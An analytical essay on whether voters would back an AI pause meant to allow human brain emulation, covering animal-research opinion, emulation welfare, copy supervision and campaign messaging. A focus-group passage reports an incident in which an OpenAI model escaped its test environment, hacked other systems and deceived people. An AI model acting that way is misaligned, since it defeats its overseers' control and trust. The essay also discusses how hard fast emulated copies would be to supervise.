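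In May 2026, acceptance of animal testing fell to a record low of 45%, with 48% calling it wrong. NAVS's *Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing* celebrates this as the first time opponents have outnumbered supporters. All three groups campaign against animal experiments, but their figures come from Gallup, and The Washington Times (2026) gives the same 45%. Opponents' three-point lead is too small to mean much, and Gallup calls opinion nearly evenly split. The 20-point fall in acceptance since 2001 is much too large to be chance.

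Gallup asked whether *medical* testing on animals is morally acceptable, without naming an animal. A respondent who said yes while thinking of mice and cancer drugs hasn't approved of scanning monkeys so that emulated humans can work on AI. Democrats are more supportive than Republicans of slowing AI but were eight points less likely to accept animal testing, so the voters most likely to support the pause are slightly less likely to accept the research.

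European polls have found more support for experiments on mice than on monkeys, though the best-known figures are old. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 66% agreed that scientists should be allowed to do research on animals like mice if it produced new information about human health problems, and 18% disagreed. When asked about experiments on "animals like dogs and monkeys" to help with human health problems, 44% agreed and 37% disagreed. The mention of dogs may account for some of the difference. Ipsos MORI's 2018 survey for the British government also found much more acceptance of experiments on rats and mice than on monkeys.

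### Neuralink's monkeys

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, shows how hurried animal research can become a scandal. In 2022 the Physicians Committee filed a complaint about 23 monkeys the company had used at the University of California, Davis. Neuralink denied mistreating them but said vets had advised it to put six down, four of them because of suspected infections linked to the implants. Musk later claimed that no monkey had died because of an implant, which is hard to reconcile with his company's account.

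In December 2022, Reuters reported that Neuralink had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. Employees told Reuters that Musk's demands for speed had led to botched experiments, which the company then had to repeat on more animals. The US Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Animal Welfare Act, said in 2023 that it had found no violations other than a previously reported one from 2019.

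Despite the controversy, regulators approved the company's human trial in 2023. Zanichelli and colleagues describe paralysed volunteers using the implant to control a computer for an average of 6.5 hours a day. People who were uneasy about the monkey experiments could also see that the research had helped paralysed people.

An uploading programme would have the same reason to hurry but would produce no comparable results until late in the process. Delays would prolong the AI pause, so officials would presumably press the laboratories to work faster. If haste ruined experiments, as Neuralink's employees said it did there, the programme would use more monkeys and might not save any time.

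### Governments want fewer animal tests

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration said it wanted animal studies to become the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. That month the NIH also announced a plan to reduce animal use, and in July it said it would stop issuing funding calls limited to animal research. In a November 2025 strategy, Britain promised to replace several routine tests and to reduce some drug tests on dogs and primates by 2030.

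These policies mostly concern drug and chemical testing, where cell cultures and computer models can sometimes replace animals. None of them bans brain mapping, and the NIH is funding it through BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme launched in 2023. The Francis Crick Institute's *Can X-rays reveal how the brain is wired?* (2026) describes a new grant from the programme for an X-ray technique that researchers hope to use "in mice, and maybe one day, humans". But a government that had promised to use fewer monkeys would be embarrassed to fund a large new monkey programme.

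European law could be a more direct obstacle. It allows experiments on monkeys only for basic research, preserving a species, or work on debilitating or life-threatening human illnesses, and only if no other species is suitable. Mapping a macaque's brain to learn how brains work would probably count as basic research. But if the declared purpose were to produce emulated humans who could replace AI, opponents could argue in court that the mapping fitted none of these categories.

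### Could human tissue replace the monkeys?

Researchers already use some human brain tissue. The cubic millimetre of human cortex in the table came from an operation for epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy tissue to reach what is underneath, and laboratories can keep slices of it alive long enough to test individual neurons. People could also leave their whole brains to a programme for mapping.

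Human tissue could therefore replace monkeys in much of the work on structure, but recording neural activity in people is harder. The MICrONS mouse was genetically modified to make its neurons glow, which isn't an option for patients. Instead, researchers have inserted fine probes into patients' brains during surgery. In one study of eight patients, the probes recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes, compared with nearly 20 hours of recordings from the MICrONS mouse.

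Researchers could perhaps record from a piece of brain that a surgeon was about to remove, then map that same piece. This would give them matching recordings and maps from humans without using monkeys, but only for small areas of diseased brains. It probably wouldn't satisfy an ethics board that wanted to see a whole primate brain emulated first.

### Would a bigger benefit make animal research acceptable?

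Supporters of uploading could also argue that people will tolerate more animal research if the benefit is large enough. British law works roughly this way. *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains that every project using living vertebrates, or cephalopods such as octopuses, needs a licence, and that every application must assess the project's harms and benefits. If uploading prevented human extinction, the benefit would easily outweigh the harm to a few hundred macaques.

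However, a licensing committee would have to consider how likely the benefit was, which depends on disputed claims about AI and on whether emulation works. The public also doesn't seem to judge animal use only by its benefits. Gallup found that 57% of Americans accept wearing animal fur, 12 points more than accept medical testing on animals, although medicine is surely more useful than fur.

A more modest argument is that emulation would eventually spare animals. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that simulated mice might replace real ones in some experiments. Dueweke (2025) describes an early step towards this, a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, which researchers can use to study how Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads. This simulation can't be a copy of any particular mouse, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex. If somebody built an accurate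 copy, giving it epilepsy might be cruel.

### The emulated mouse

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, expects researchers to start with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies and then move on to mice, according to Inverse. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he argues that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail is being cruel in the same way as someone who pinches a real mouse's tail.

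Sandberg doesn't claim to know whether software can suffer, and he told Live Science that people probably won't agree on this and that there is no easy way to prove it. BioEdge reports that his rule for dealing with the uncertainty is to treat every emulation as if it might have the same kind of mind as the animal it copies. Researchers would then treat an emulated fly about as carefully as a real fly, and an emulated mouse about as carefully as a laboratory mouse.

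Protecting emulated mice would be fairly easy, since scientists already have procedures for protecting real ones, and failing to do so could be terrible if software can suffer. Operators could run a thousand copies of one emulated mouse at 100 times normal speed, and in a single day the copies would live through a combined total of about 274 years. Early emulations would probably also have faults, and a fault could accidentally leave a mouse in constant pain. Someone who is sure that software can't be conscious will still think these protections waste effort.

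Sandberg proposes giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, Gizmodo reports. These could in principle work perfectly and have no side effects. But they would make the emulation less realistic, so a researcher checking that it behaved exactly like the original mouse would have a reason to switch them off.

British animal research law would probably not protect the emulated mouse, because it covers only living animals. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends mainly on designing good institutions, and that several competing institutions are more likely to succeed than a single central authority. A programme built around an AI pause might well be a state monopoly, in which one authority would run the emulations and decide how to treat them while under pressure to finish quickly.

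There is no known poll on emulated animals, and most people would probably care less about them than about living monkeys. But the programme's officials would have to take a position on whether emulated animals could suffer. If they dismissed a distressed emulated macaque as software, they would find it harder to persuade the public a few years later that an emulated human was a person who could be trusted.

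## Whether emulated humans would seem safer than AI

Advocates of uploading expect emulated humans to be safer than AI because they would have human values and a known character. Critics answer that nobody knows how a person would behave if she had a thousand copies of herself and thought a hundred times faster than everyone else. No known survey has asked people whether they would trust emulated humans more than AI. The closest evidence is discouraging for advocates, since 59% of Americans in a 2023 survey opposed mind uploading and about 70% wanted to ban sentient AI.

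### Why a human mind might be safer

Developers train an AI model until it behaves well in tests, but they can't reliably tell what goals it has acquired. An emulation of Maria, the volunteer from the earlier examples, would start with goals that other people understand. She would love her children and want humanity to survive. She would also have forty years of history that a newly trained AI lacks, so a selection panel could ask former colleagues how she treated junior staff and whether she kept promises when it was hard to.

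People also have a lot of practice judging other people, and they know roughly what resentment or exhaustion sounds like. They would lose some of this advantage with an emulation, because she or her operators might be able to adjust her artificial voice and face.

Advocates only need an emulated human like Maria to be safer than an AI. Some people who want a pause think a long moratorium is safest, emulating humans is next safest, and building superintelligence with machine learning is most dangerous.

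But Maria's references describe someone who needed sleep, depended on other people's cooperation and could go to prison. A human brain and human emotions don't guarantee safety, since dictators have them too. Humans are fairly safe for one another partly because no individual is much more powerful than everyone else combined, and an emulation might be the first exception.

Any safety from emulations might also be temporary. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point" but says it may help people build safe AI. The public would therefore be trusting emulations with a task that Yudkowsky and Soares consider too dangerous for people today.

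### A thousand copies at a hundred times human speed

Suppose the operators make 1,000 copies of Maria and run each at 100 times human speed. In one calendar year, each copy lives through 100 years, and together they do 100,000 person-years of work, about as much as 2,500 people do in 40-year careers.

The copies would be an enormous advantage for work that mostly requires thinking. They wouldn't be quite as useful as 100,000 different researchers hired for a year, because they would share Maria's blind spots, and experiments on physical equipment would still run at ordinary speed.

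The programme would be very hard to supervise. In the 16 hours a supervisor spent at home, the copies would live through more than two months. Monthly inspections would be about eight years apart for them. If reading their work took a tenth as long as producing it, the programme would need 10,000 full-time readers to keep up.

The operators could use other emulations as inspectors, but then the public would have to trust the inspectors. The operators could also slow the copies down, but at normal human speed the same 1,000 copies would need a century to do 100,000 person-years of work, and the AI pause might have to last that long too. They would therefore have a strong reason to run the copies too fast for biological humans to follow.

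A long wait for the first emulation could make this problem worse. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If neuroscience took another fifty years while computers kept improving, operators might be able to run thousands of fast emulations almost immediately after the first. Hardware limits like those in MIRI's draft treaty could prevent this, provided the emulation programme had to obey them.

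### Whether Maria would stay Maria

By the end of that year, each copy would have a century of extra memories, mostly of working with other copies of herself, and nobody has ever lived like that. She could lose interest in the slow people outside without deciding to harm them, and her friends' references would describe the person she was a hundred years earlier in her experience.

The operators could limit this drift by restarting every copy from the original scan after each subjective year. They would have to do this about every three and a half days, ending about 100,000 runs over the calendar year. The copies could leave written notes for their successors, but would lose everything else they had learned. If ending a run counts as killing someone, many people would find this safeguard worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

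Operators who learned to edit an emulation might make her less homesick, more diligent or more intelligent. Each edit would also weaken the argument that the public knows what kind of person she is, yet the upload proposal depends on emulations becoming more capable than people are now.

Even a kind emulation could unintentionally do terrible damage. If it became far more intelligent and had millions of years to think, it might run a physics experiment whose danger it had overlooked, or sincerely conclude that everyone would be better off inside a computer.

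Supporters reply that more intelligent people should be better at foreseeing disasters. They would upload many different people and increase their abilities slowly, so that nobody got far ahead of the rest. This is a sensible plan, but somebody would have to enforce the slow pace on people already cleverer than their supervisors. Critics who reject the plan face a difficulty too, because if even carefully enhanced humans can't be trusted to avoid catastrophic mistakes, it is hard to see who could ever build superintelligence safely, and a temporary pause would only postpone the problem.

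### Copies that agree to die

Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, examines how competition might change the kinds of emulated human that exist. Suppose an employer needs a thousand workers for one afternoon. If it copies Maria, who wants every copy to live on afterwards, it has to pay for a thousand minds indefinitely. If it copies somebody who doesn't mind their copies being deleted as long as the group succeeds, it saves that money. Employers would therefore copy the second person more often.

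This selection doesn't require anyone to raise children, so it could happen very quickly. Shulman expects it to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the whole. A human dictator relies on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, but a ruler whose officials were all loyal copies of himself would have much less to fear from them.

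Shulman warns that groups of emulations copied from the same person could override human values, but thinks they might also help solve global coordination problems. For example, identical inspectors in every country might be very good at enforcing a treaty. That would reassure the public only if people trusted the person who had been copied.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He presents the paper as supporting the view, which he disputed with Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a crowded, competitive economy instead. Most of its emulations are copies of a few hundred very productive people, and a typical one runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Biological humans can no longer compete for jobs, so they live on their investments, if they have any.

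Hanson thinks the emulations would have some reason to respect human property, because they would rely on the same laws to protect their own. That might reassure voters who mainly feared extinction, but probably not those with a mortgage and no investments.

### Whether emulation research would help AI developers

Researchers would produce many incomplete emulations before a complete one, and the incomplete ones might also be dangerous. A partial emulation could capture how the brain learns without reproducing anyone's character. An AI developer could copy that method into a system that learned like a person but had no affection for people. Recordings of human brain activity might also be useful to AI developers, who can train models to imitate them.

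*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this objection and describes two cases in which it would fail. Partial emulations might be hard for others to exploit, or another group might already have discovered the dangerous algorithms. In the second case, an emulation project would add little risk and might be worth speeding up.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* gives a more optimistic view from the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, who concluded that emulation research may not help AI developers very much. An engineer might copy a brain without understanding its algorithms, just as somebody can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

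The objection seems stronger than the reply. The plans by Zanichelli and colleagues involve learning how structure predicts activity in worms, flies and mice, which requires some understanding of how brains compute. An AI pause would limit what law-abiding developers could do with this knowledge, but people breaking the pause would have it too.

Advocates would then have to decide whether to publish the research. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open emulation technology would be safer if computers can be kept secure, but possibly more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open research and free software. The forum post considers a closed project, which would make it harder for others to take partial results. Outsiders could check the software if it were open, but with a closed project the public would have to trust emulated humans on the word of the organisation that ran them.

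### What Americans think of digital minds

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed 1,099 American adults about several kinds of digital mind from May to July 2023. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the results, weighted to match the national population.

The AIMS survey asked two questions about mind uploading. One asked whether respondents supported people using future technology to upload their minds. The other gave arguments on both sides, saying that uploaded people could use fewer resources, avoid disease and have "a greater ability to improve the world", but might no longer be truly human and might neglect the real world. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 59% were opposed overall, but doesn't specify which question it used.

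Of the same respondents, 69% supported a six-month pause in AI development. So unless many people had no opinion on uploading, at least a fifth of the sample must have supported a pause and opposed uploading. No known survey comes closer to asking about the combined proposal. But neither question described uploading as a way to make AI safe, and some opponents of uploading might have accepted it for that purpose.

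Support for banning related technologies was even higher. The figures below exclude people with no opinion. The 2021 figures come from *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), which covered 1,232 Americans.

| Proposed ban | 2021 | 2023 survey on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient robots or AIs | 58% | 70% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63% | 71% |
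| Robot-human hybrids | 65% | 72% |

The increase may be smaller than it looks. The 2023 survey focused on risks, which probably made people more cautious. A separate 2023 survey that focused on morality found 62% support for banning sentient AI. Agreement bias probably also inflated the figures. In the survey on AI safety, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the wording was reversed.

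Emulated humans could fall under all three bans. The definition of "robots/AIs" shown to respondents in the 2023 survey included "virtual copies of human brains", so anyone who took it literally and supported the first ban was opposing conscious emulations. Most people were presumably thinking of robots. Even so, if advocates assured voters that Maria's emulation really felt affection for humanity, they would be describing the kind of machine that most respondents wanted to ban.

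These results are less favourable than those of the Helsinki group, whose largest sample mildly approved of Henry's upload. The questions and samples differ. The Helsinki group recruited that sample through Prolific, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) shows how much that can affect measured attitudes to AI.

In late 2024, researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and to a more representative sample of 1,099. Support for banning sentient AI was 57% on Prolific and 66% in the other sample. The Prolific respondents were more liberal, more familiar with AI and less religious, but the measured demographic differences did not reliably explain the gap in attitudes. The Helsinki respondents were also unusually secular, so their approval of uploading is probably higher than the public's.

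### Concern without equality

People can want to protect a digital mind without trusting it. Respondents to the 2021 survey felt more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains (an average of 3.33) than for characters in video games (2.46). For sentient AIs in general, 82% agreed that society should protect them from people who would deliberately hurt them. But only 37% supported giving them legal rights, and 80% thought AIs should be subservient to humans.

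If people applied those answers to Maria, they would forbid her operators to torture her but still expect her to obey them, which would amount to slavery. People might change their answers after meeting an emulation who remembered being a schoolteacher, and become kinder to her or more frightened of her.

Experiments on humanlike machines suggest that emulated humans could seem either safer or more unsettling than AI. In a 2014 study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a human voice. But Gray and Wegner found in 2012 that a computer that could supposedly feel unnerved people more than one that could only plan and act. An emulated human would have a familiar voice and, if the programme's claims were right, feelings.

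Pauketat and colleagues also found that Americans who attributed more mind to chatbots and similar AI models tended to trust AI more and feel less threatened by it. This could help advocates but is only a correlation. People who already like AI may be more willing to believe it has a mind.

All of these machines were harmless to the participants. Trusting a talking car to stay in its lane is very different from trusting a thousand researchers who may soon be more powerful than the government.

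### Brain chips as a milder case

Brain chips are a much smaller step than uploading, because the person keeps her body and lives at the same speed as everyone else. Yet in Pew's 2021 survey, most people thought widespread use of chips for faster thinking would be bad for society, while 77% favoured chips to let paralysed people move. As with gene editing, people were far more willing to accept repairing an injury than improving a healthy person.

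The argument that emulated humans will solve alignment depends on them being faster and eventually cleverer than other people, which is what Pew's respondents disliked about brain chips.

### The fears that emulated humans would leave in place

Someone who fears that AI will have alien goals has a reason to prefer an emulated human. That reason doesn't extend to people who fear losing their jobs to AI, because a firm could copy the best accountant it could find, run the copies day and night, and pay mainly for electricity.

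Emulated workers might even create a conflict over voting rights that AI does not. If each copy of a person had a vote, whoever owned the computers could add a thousand voters in an afternoon. If the copies had no vote, the state would deny political rights to people who remembered having them.

A government could try to remove the fear of replacement by allowing emulated humans to do only alignment research. Workers might accept this sensible condition. But companies would want the restriction lifted as soon as they saw how productive the emulations were, and voters would have to believe that every later government would resist that pressure.

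Pollsters could test whether people regard emulated humans as a safer alternative to AI or as another version of it. They could tell one randomly chosen group that AI systems would do the alignment research, another that emulated humans would do it, and a third that ordinary scientists would do it but take much longer, and then compare the groups' answers.

### Who would be copied, and who would control the copies

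Selection would matter far more for a team of copies of one person than for an ordinary research team. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is ruthless and hides it from the selection panel. A team of 1,000 different people would contain about ten such candidates, and the other 990 could watch them. A team of 1,000 copies of one person would have a 99% chance of containing none and a 1% chance of being entirely ruthless.

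The programme could reduce this danger by scanning more people. But if scanning is destructive, each extra volunteer would die. A programme with only five suitable volunteers would have to either make many copies of each or do much less work. We can infer little about those five from the weak link between Machiavellianism and approval of uploading.

Even trustworthy emulations could do harm if someone untrustworthy controlled them. An operator might order Maria to write cyberweapons, run a group of copies hidden from the inspectors, or alter her until she obeyed. Anyone who stole the file would have the same power. For this reason, Eckersley and Sandberg closely link the danger of emulation to whether defenders can secure computers against attackers.

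Americans don't seem to trust any organisation with this power. According to the Sentience Institute, only 23% of adults in 2023 trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of all its versions. Yet when respondents rated parts of the AI industry and its oversight, they trusted governments less than companies or engineers.

Many of the same people wanted the government to regulate AI, so distrust doesn't always stop people from giving the state more power. But regulating a company is a more limited power than owning a thousand people who can be copied. A voter could accept everything the advocates said about Maria's character and still reject the programme because of who would give her orders.

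## Arguing for a pause from safety or from uploading

Campaigners for an AI pause could tell voters that AI is dangerous, that a pause would give researchers time to produce emulated humans, or both. Message tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people respond more to messages about job losses, harm to children and real incidents than to warnings of extinction. Nobody appears to have tested uploading as a reason for a pause. But if two thirds of voters already support a pause on safety grounds, mentioning uploading could lose more support than it gains, even if it puts off only a small share of them.

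### Which dangers move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

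Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk, such as human extinction, came last. Trippenbach and colleagues overstate this last result in their abstract, which puts existential risk last in every demographic group. In their results, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

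One badly chosen message can also lower a theme's average. Without a poorly rated message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", the mental health theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst. Better-worded extinction messages might have raised that theme's score too, although theme generally mattered more than message style.

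The test shows that extinction moves people less than jobs do, but any ranking puts some reason last, and extinction might still move many people when presented on its own. In FLI's survey, where respondents rated each reason separately, two thirds called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The result for jobs may also be too optimistic. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this concern to political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

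Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak result for extinction with three findings from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. If they are right, uploading could have similar trouble, since an advocate would have to talk about volunteers dying for a technology nobody has seen work.

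### Making the danger believable

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they were reacting as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an order of argument that worked with all four groups:

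1. AI is already causing problems with jobs, data centres, children, privacy and dehumanisation.
2. More serious problems are starting to appear. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. In future, people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI could become a threat by itself.
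4. The government should therefore introduce specific rules, such as safety tests, incident reports and a "kill switch".

The July script supported the third step with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious used the Hugging Face incident instead, and participants stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

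The incident probably made the difference, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, and its summary doesn't include dial scores or the number of participants.

The successful script asked for guardrails rather than a pause, and participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for guardrails can therefore do without the extinction argument, which came last in Trippenbach's test. But campaigners for a pause lasting decades probably need voters to believe it, because milder laws could deal with most of the everyday problems.

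Advocates of uploading would find it even harder to make their case believable. They have no equivalent of the Hugging Face incident, since nobody has emulated even a worm's brain activity. They would have to ask people to trust experts' predictions, which failed with conservatives in July.

Uploading would also clash with one of the arguments that worked. In July, Engagious tested the claim that AI is making people dumber, but participants who used AI didn't think this was true of themselves. The replacement, "AI is dehumanizing", scored much better, especially with liberals. Campaigners who call AI dehumanizing would find it awkward to explain that the long-term plan is to upload some people's minds.

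### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument can change some people's minds about extinction, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

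About 180 people came to the event, and 89 completed surveys before and after it that could be matched. Respondents chose from ranges of probability to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates the effect because the median could only jump from one range to the next.

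People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts find the argument unconvincing, but the newcomers' response is encouraging for campaigners, since most voters are more like the newcomers than the experts.

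However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the change lasted.

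The Harvard survey had no questions about whole brain emulation or a pause. An attendee could leave more frightened of AI and still prefer guardrails to a pause.

### The nearest thing to a test of uploading

No published message test seems to have offered uploading, or any other form of human enhancement, as a reason to pause AI. The nearest substitute is the 2023 survey by Pauketat and colleagues, which included one question about uploading with arguments and one without. Neither question mentioned safer AI. Everyone received the same arguments, so a difference between the two answers would be weak evidence that the arguments had changed anyone's mind.

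The survey's link between feeling threatened by AI and seeing less mind in it also suggests a risk for campaigners who want to argue for a pause on both grounds. If frightening people about AI makes them colder towards digital minds in general, a successful safety campaign could make them less willing to accept emulated humans. Advocates would then have to persuade voters to trust emulated humans while still fearing AI.

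### How much support uploading could cost

Suppose a share *p* of voters supports a pause on safety grounds. Campaigners then announce that the pause is also meant to allow time for uploading. This wins over a share *g* of the people who did not support the pause and drives away a share *l* of those who did. The change in support is:

*g*(1 − *p*) − *lp*

The announcement reduces support if *l* is greater than *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Data for Progress found 68% support for the Sanders–Casar proposal. At that level of support, and assuming *g* is 10%, the announcement gains 3.2 points, so overall support falls if more than about 4.7% of supporters (roughly one in 21) leave.

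The starting level of support matters a lot. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 21% chose a temporary ban over mandatory guardrails. The table shows how many supporters campaigners could accept losing in each case. All the values of *g* are assumptions.

| Non-supporters won over (*g*) | Supporters they could lose, starting from 68% | Supporters they could lose, starting from 21% |
|---|---|---|
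| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 20% | 9.4% | 75.2% |

If a campaign starts with 21% support, most of the people it needs to recruit prefer guardrails to a ban, and the prospect of uploading gives them no reason to think that guardrails would fail. This weakens the case for risking an appeal to uploading, even though such a campaign has many more people to recruit and fewer to lose than one that starts with more support.

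Even 10% may be too optimistic. People who love the idea of uploading but oppose a pause might reasonably expect advanced AI to invent uploading sooner. Few people reject a pause simply because they want AI as fast as possible. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that only 5% support developing expert-level or superhuman AI "as quickly as possible".

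Losses, however, could easily exceed 4.7%. The Sentience Institute's 2023 figures suggest that at least three in ten supporters of a pause opposed uploading. If one in six of those opponents withdrew their support, the assumed gain would be cancelled. Most might stay, because people can dislike uploading and still want protection from AI. But some religious supporters would have a strong reason to leave, as would workers who wanted a pause to protect their jobs from any kind of digital replacement.

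The formula leaves out how strongly people feel. Losing a few thousand people who call Congress could hurt a campaign more than losing a million who tell a pollster they mildly agree. The formula also assumes that everyone hears about uploading. If only half the public did, both the gain and the loss would normally halve, so an argument that lost support overall would still do so. Opponents of the pause could make the result worse by publicizing uploading mainly to the people most likely to object, such as churchgoers.

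### The best case for naming uploading

Supporters of the upload rationale could argue that fear is a poor basis for a policy that has to last decades. Under the safety rationale, people would give up the benefits of better AI to prevent a disaster, but they couldn't see that it had been prevented. Uploading would give them something to look forward to. Supporters could also answer the common objection that a pause only postpones the problem, by explaining why uploaded people might solve it where today's researchers would fail.

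Uploading also seems to give the pause a clear end point. If the pause lasts "until AI is safe", people could argue endlessly about what counts as safe, and AI companies would have a strong interest in winning that argument early. A working emulation would be easier to recognise than safe AI, and the public could follow progress from emulations of flies to mice to people.

Brain research could produce medical benefits along the way, perhaps including better treatments for epilepsy or Alzheimer's disease. The history of cloning and gene editing suggests that people will accept a disturbing technology more readily if it has a medical use. Campaigners could therefore present the programme as brain research that helps patients first and might later help with AI.

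These are reasonable arguments, but the one about an end point is weaker than it looks, because a pause on safety grounds can also have a condition for ending. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. The Statement on Superintelligence also has conditions for lifting its prohibition. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows that a widely varied coalition could agree on those conditions without agreeing on who should do the research.

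The pause would have to continue after the first human was emulated. In the plan that Soares and Yudkowsky have sketched, smarter people would still have to solve alignment before anyone built superintelligence. Voters would therefore be waiting for two uncertain things, first for emulated humans to exist and then for them to find a way to make AI safe, and the argument about what counts as safe would return at the end. If ordinary researchers solved alignment first, a pause tied to uploading might even continue for no good reason.

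According to Transformer, 34% of American adults in FLI's 2025 poll said superhuman AI should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. They might care about an end point, but they already have a condition they like. Another 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, so an end point would probably not appeal to them.

Promises of better health may not persuade people either. Engagious also tested an anti-regulation script, which promised that AI would rapidly improve health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims. A modest promise about epilepsy would be more credible than a promise of near-immortality, but also a weaker reason to pause AI, because governments can fund brain research without a pause and opponents could say that better AI would help patients sooner.

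The argument from uploading is probably most useful with the small audience that already believes AI is likely to cause extinction and that people at their present intelligence can't prevent it. They need to know what the pause is for, and uploading is one possible answer. Most voters are still deciding whether the danger is real, and for them uploading adds another strange claim to believe.

### Keeping the goal quiet

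Campaigners who accepted this reasoning might be tempted to argue publicly from safety and mention uploading only among themselves. If the campaign's leaders intend to keep AI paused until humans have been emulated, this is dishonest, because it deceives voters who think they are supporting a temporary safety measure. If uploading is just one of several things researchers might try during a pause, a campaigner can leave it out of a television advertisement without misleading anyone.

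Leading with a more popular argument isn't necessarily deceptive. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend that campaigners concerned about catastrophe start with jobs, children and mental health. They hope that public anger about harms such as chatbots' role in teenage suicide will produce compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. A parent who supported such a law would still get the protection she wanted.

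That doesn't work so well with uploading. If someone supported a pause to save his job, achieving the hidden goal of uploading would defeat the stated one.

Secrecy would also be very hard to maintain. MIRI's suggestion is already in a public document, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for human enhancement on their book's website. Any journalist or industry lobbyist could find both in a few minutes. The programme would also need new laws, including one to permit destructive scanning and probably one to exempt emulated humans from the definition of AI. Campaigners would have to reveal their plans when they asked for these laws.

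Whether hiding the goal of uploading would keep more support than naming it depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that naming it openly would win over 10% of non-supporters and drive away 10% of supporters. Support would fall from 68% to 64.4%. Now suppose that campaigners hide the goal and a newspaper exposes it. If 20% of supporters leave because they dislike uploading or feel deceived, and nobody new joins, support would fall to 54.4%. On these assumptions, hiding the goal gives higher average support only if the chance of exposure is below about 26%, and the real chance must be far higher.

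If the pause became law before anyone noticed the campaigners' hidden interest in uploading, the scandal would come while the government was trying to keep the law in force. Disclosure could also damage the safety argument. In a 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Campaigners benefit from that distrust as long as they seem more honest than the companies. If they had hidden a plan to create digital people, the companies could ask whether they had also lied about the danger.

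Campaigners could honestly avoid most of this by saying that they want a pause until AI is safe, that they disagree about how to use the time, that some of them favour uploading, and that any uploading programme would need its own vote. Yudkowsky and Soares already do something similar with enhancement. Some supporters might still leave, but fewer than if they had to accept uploading as the purpose of the pause. Campaigners would have to mean what they said, though, and accept a pause even if voters rejected uploading.

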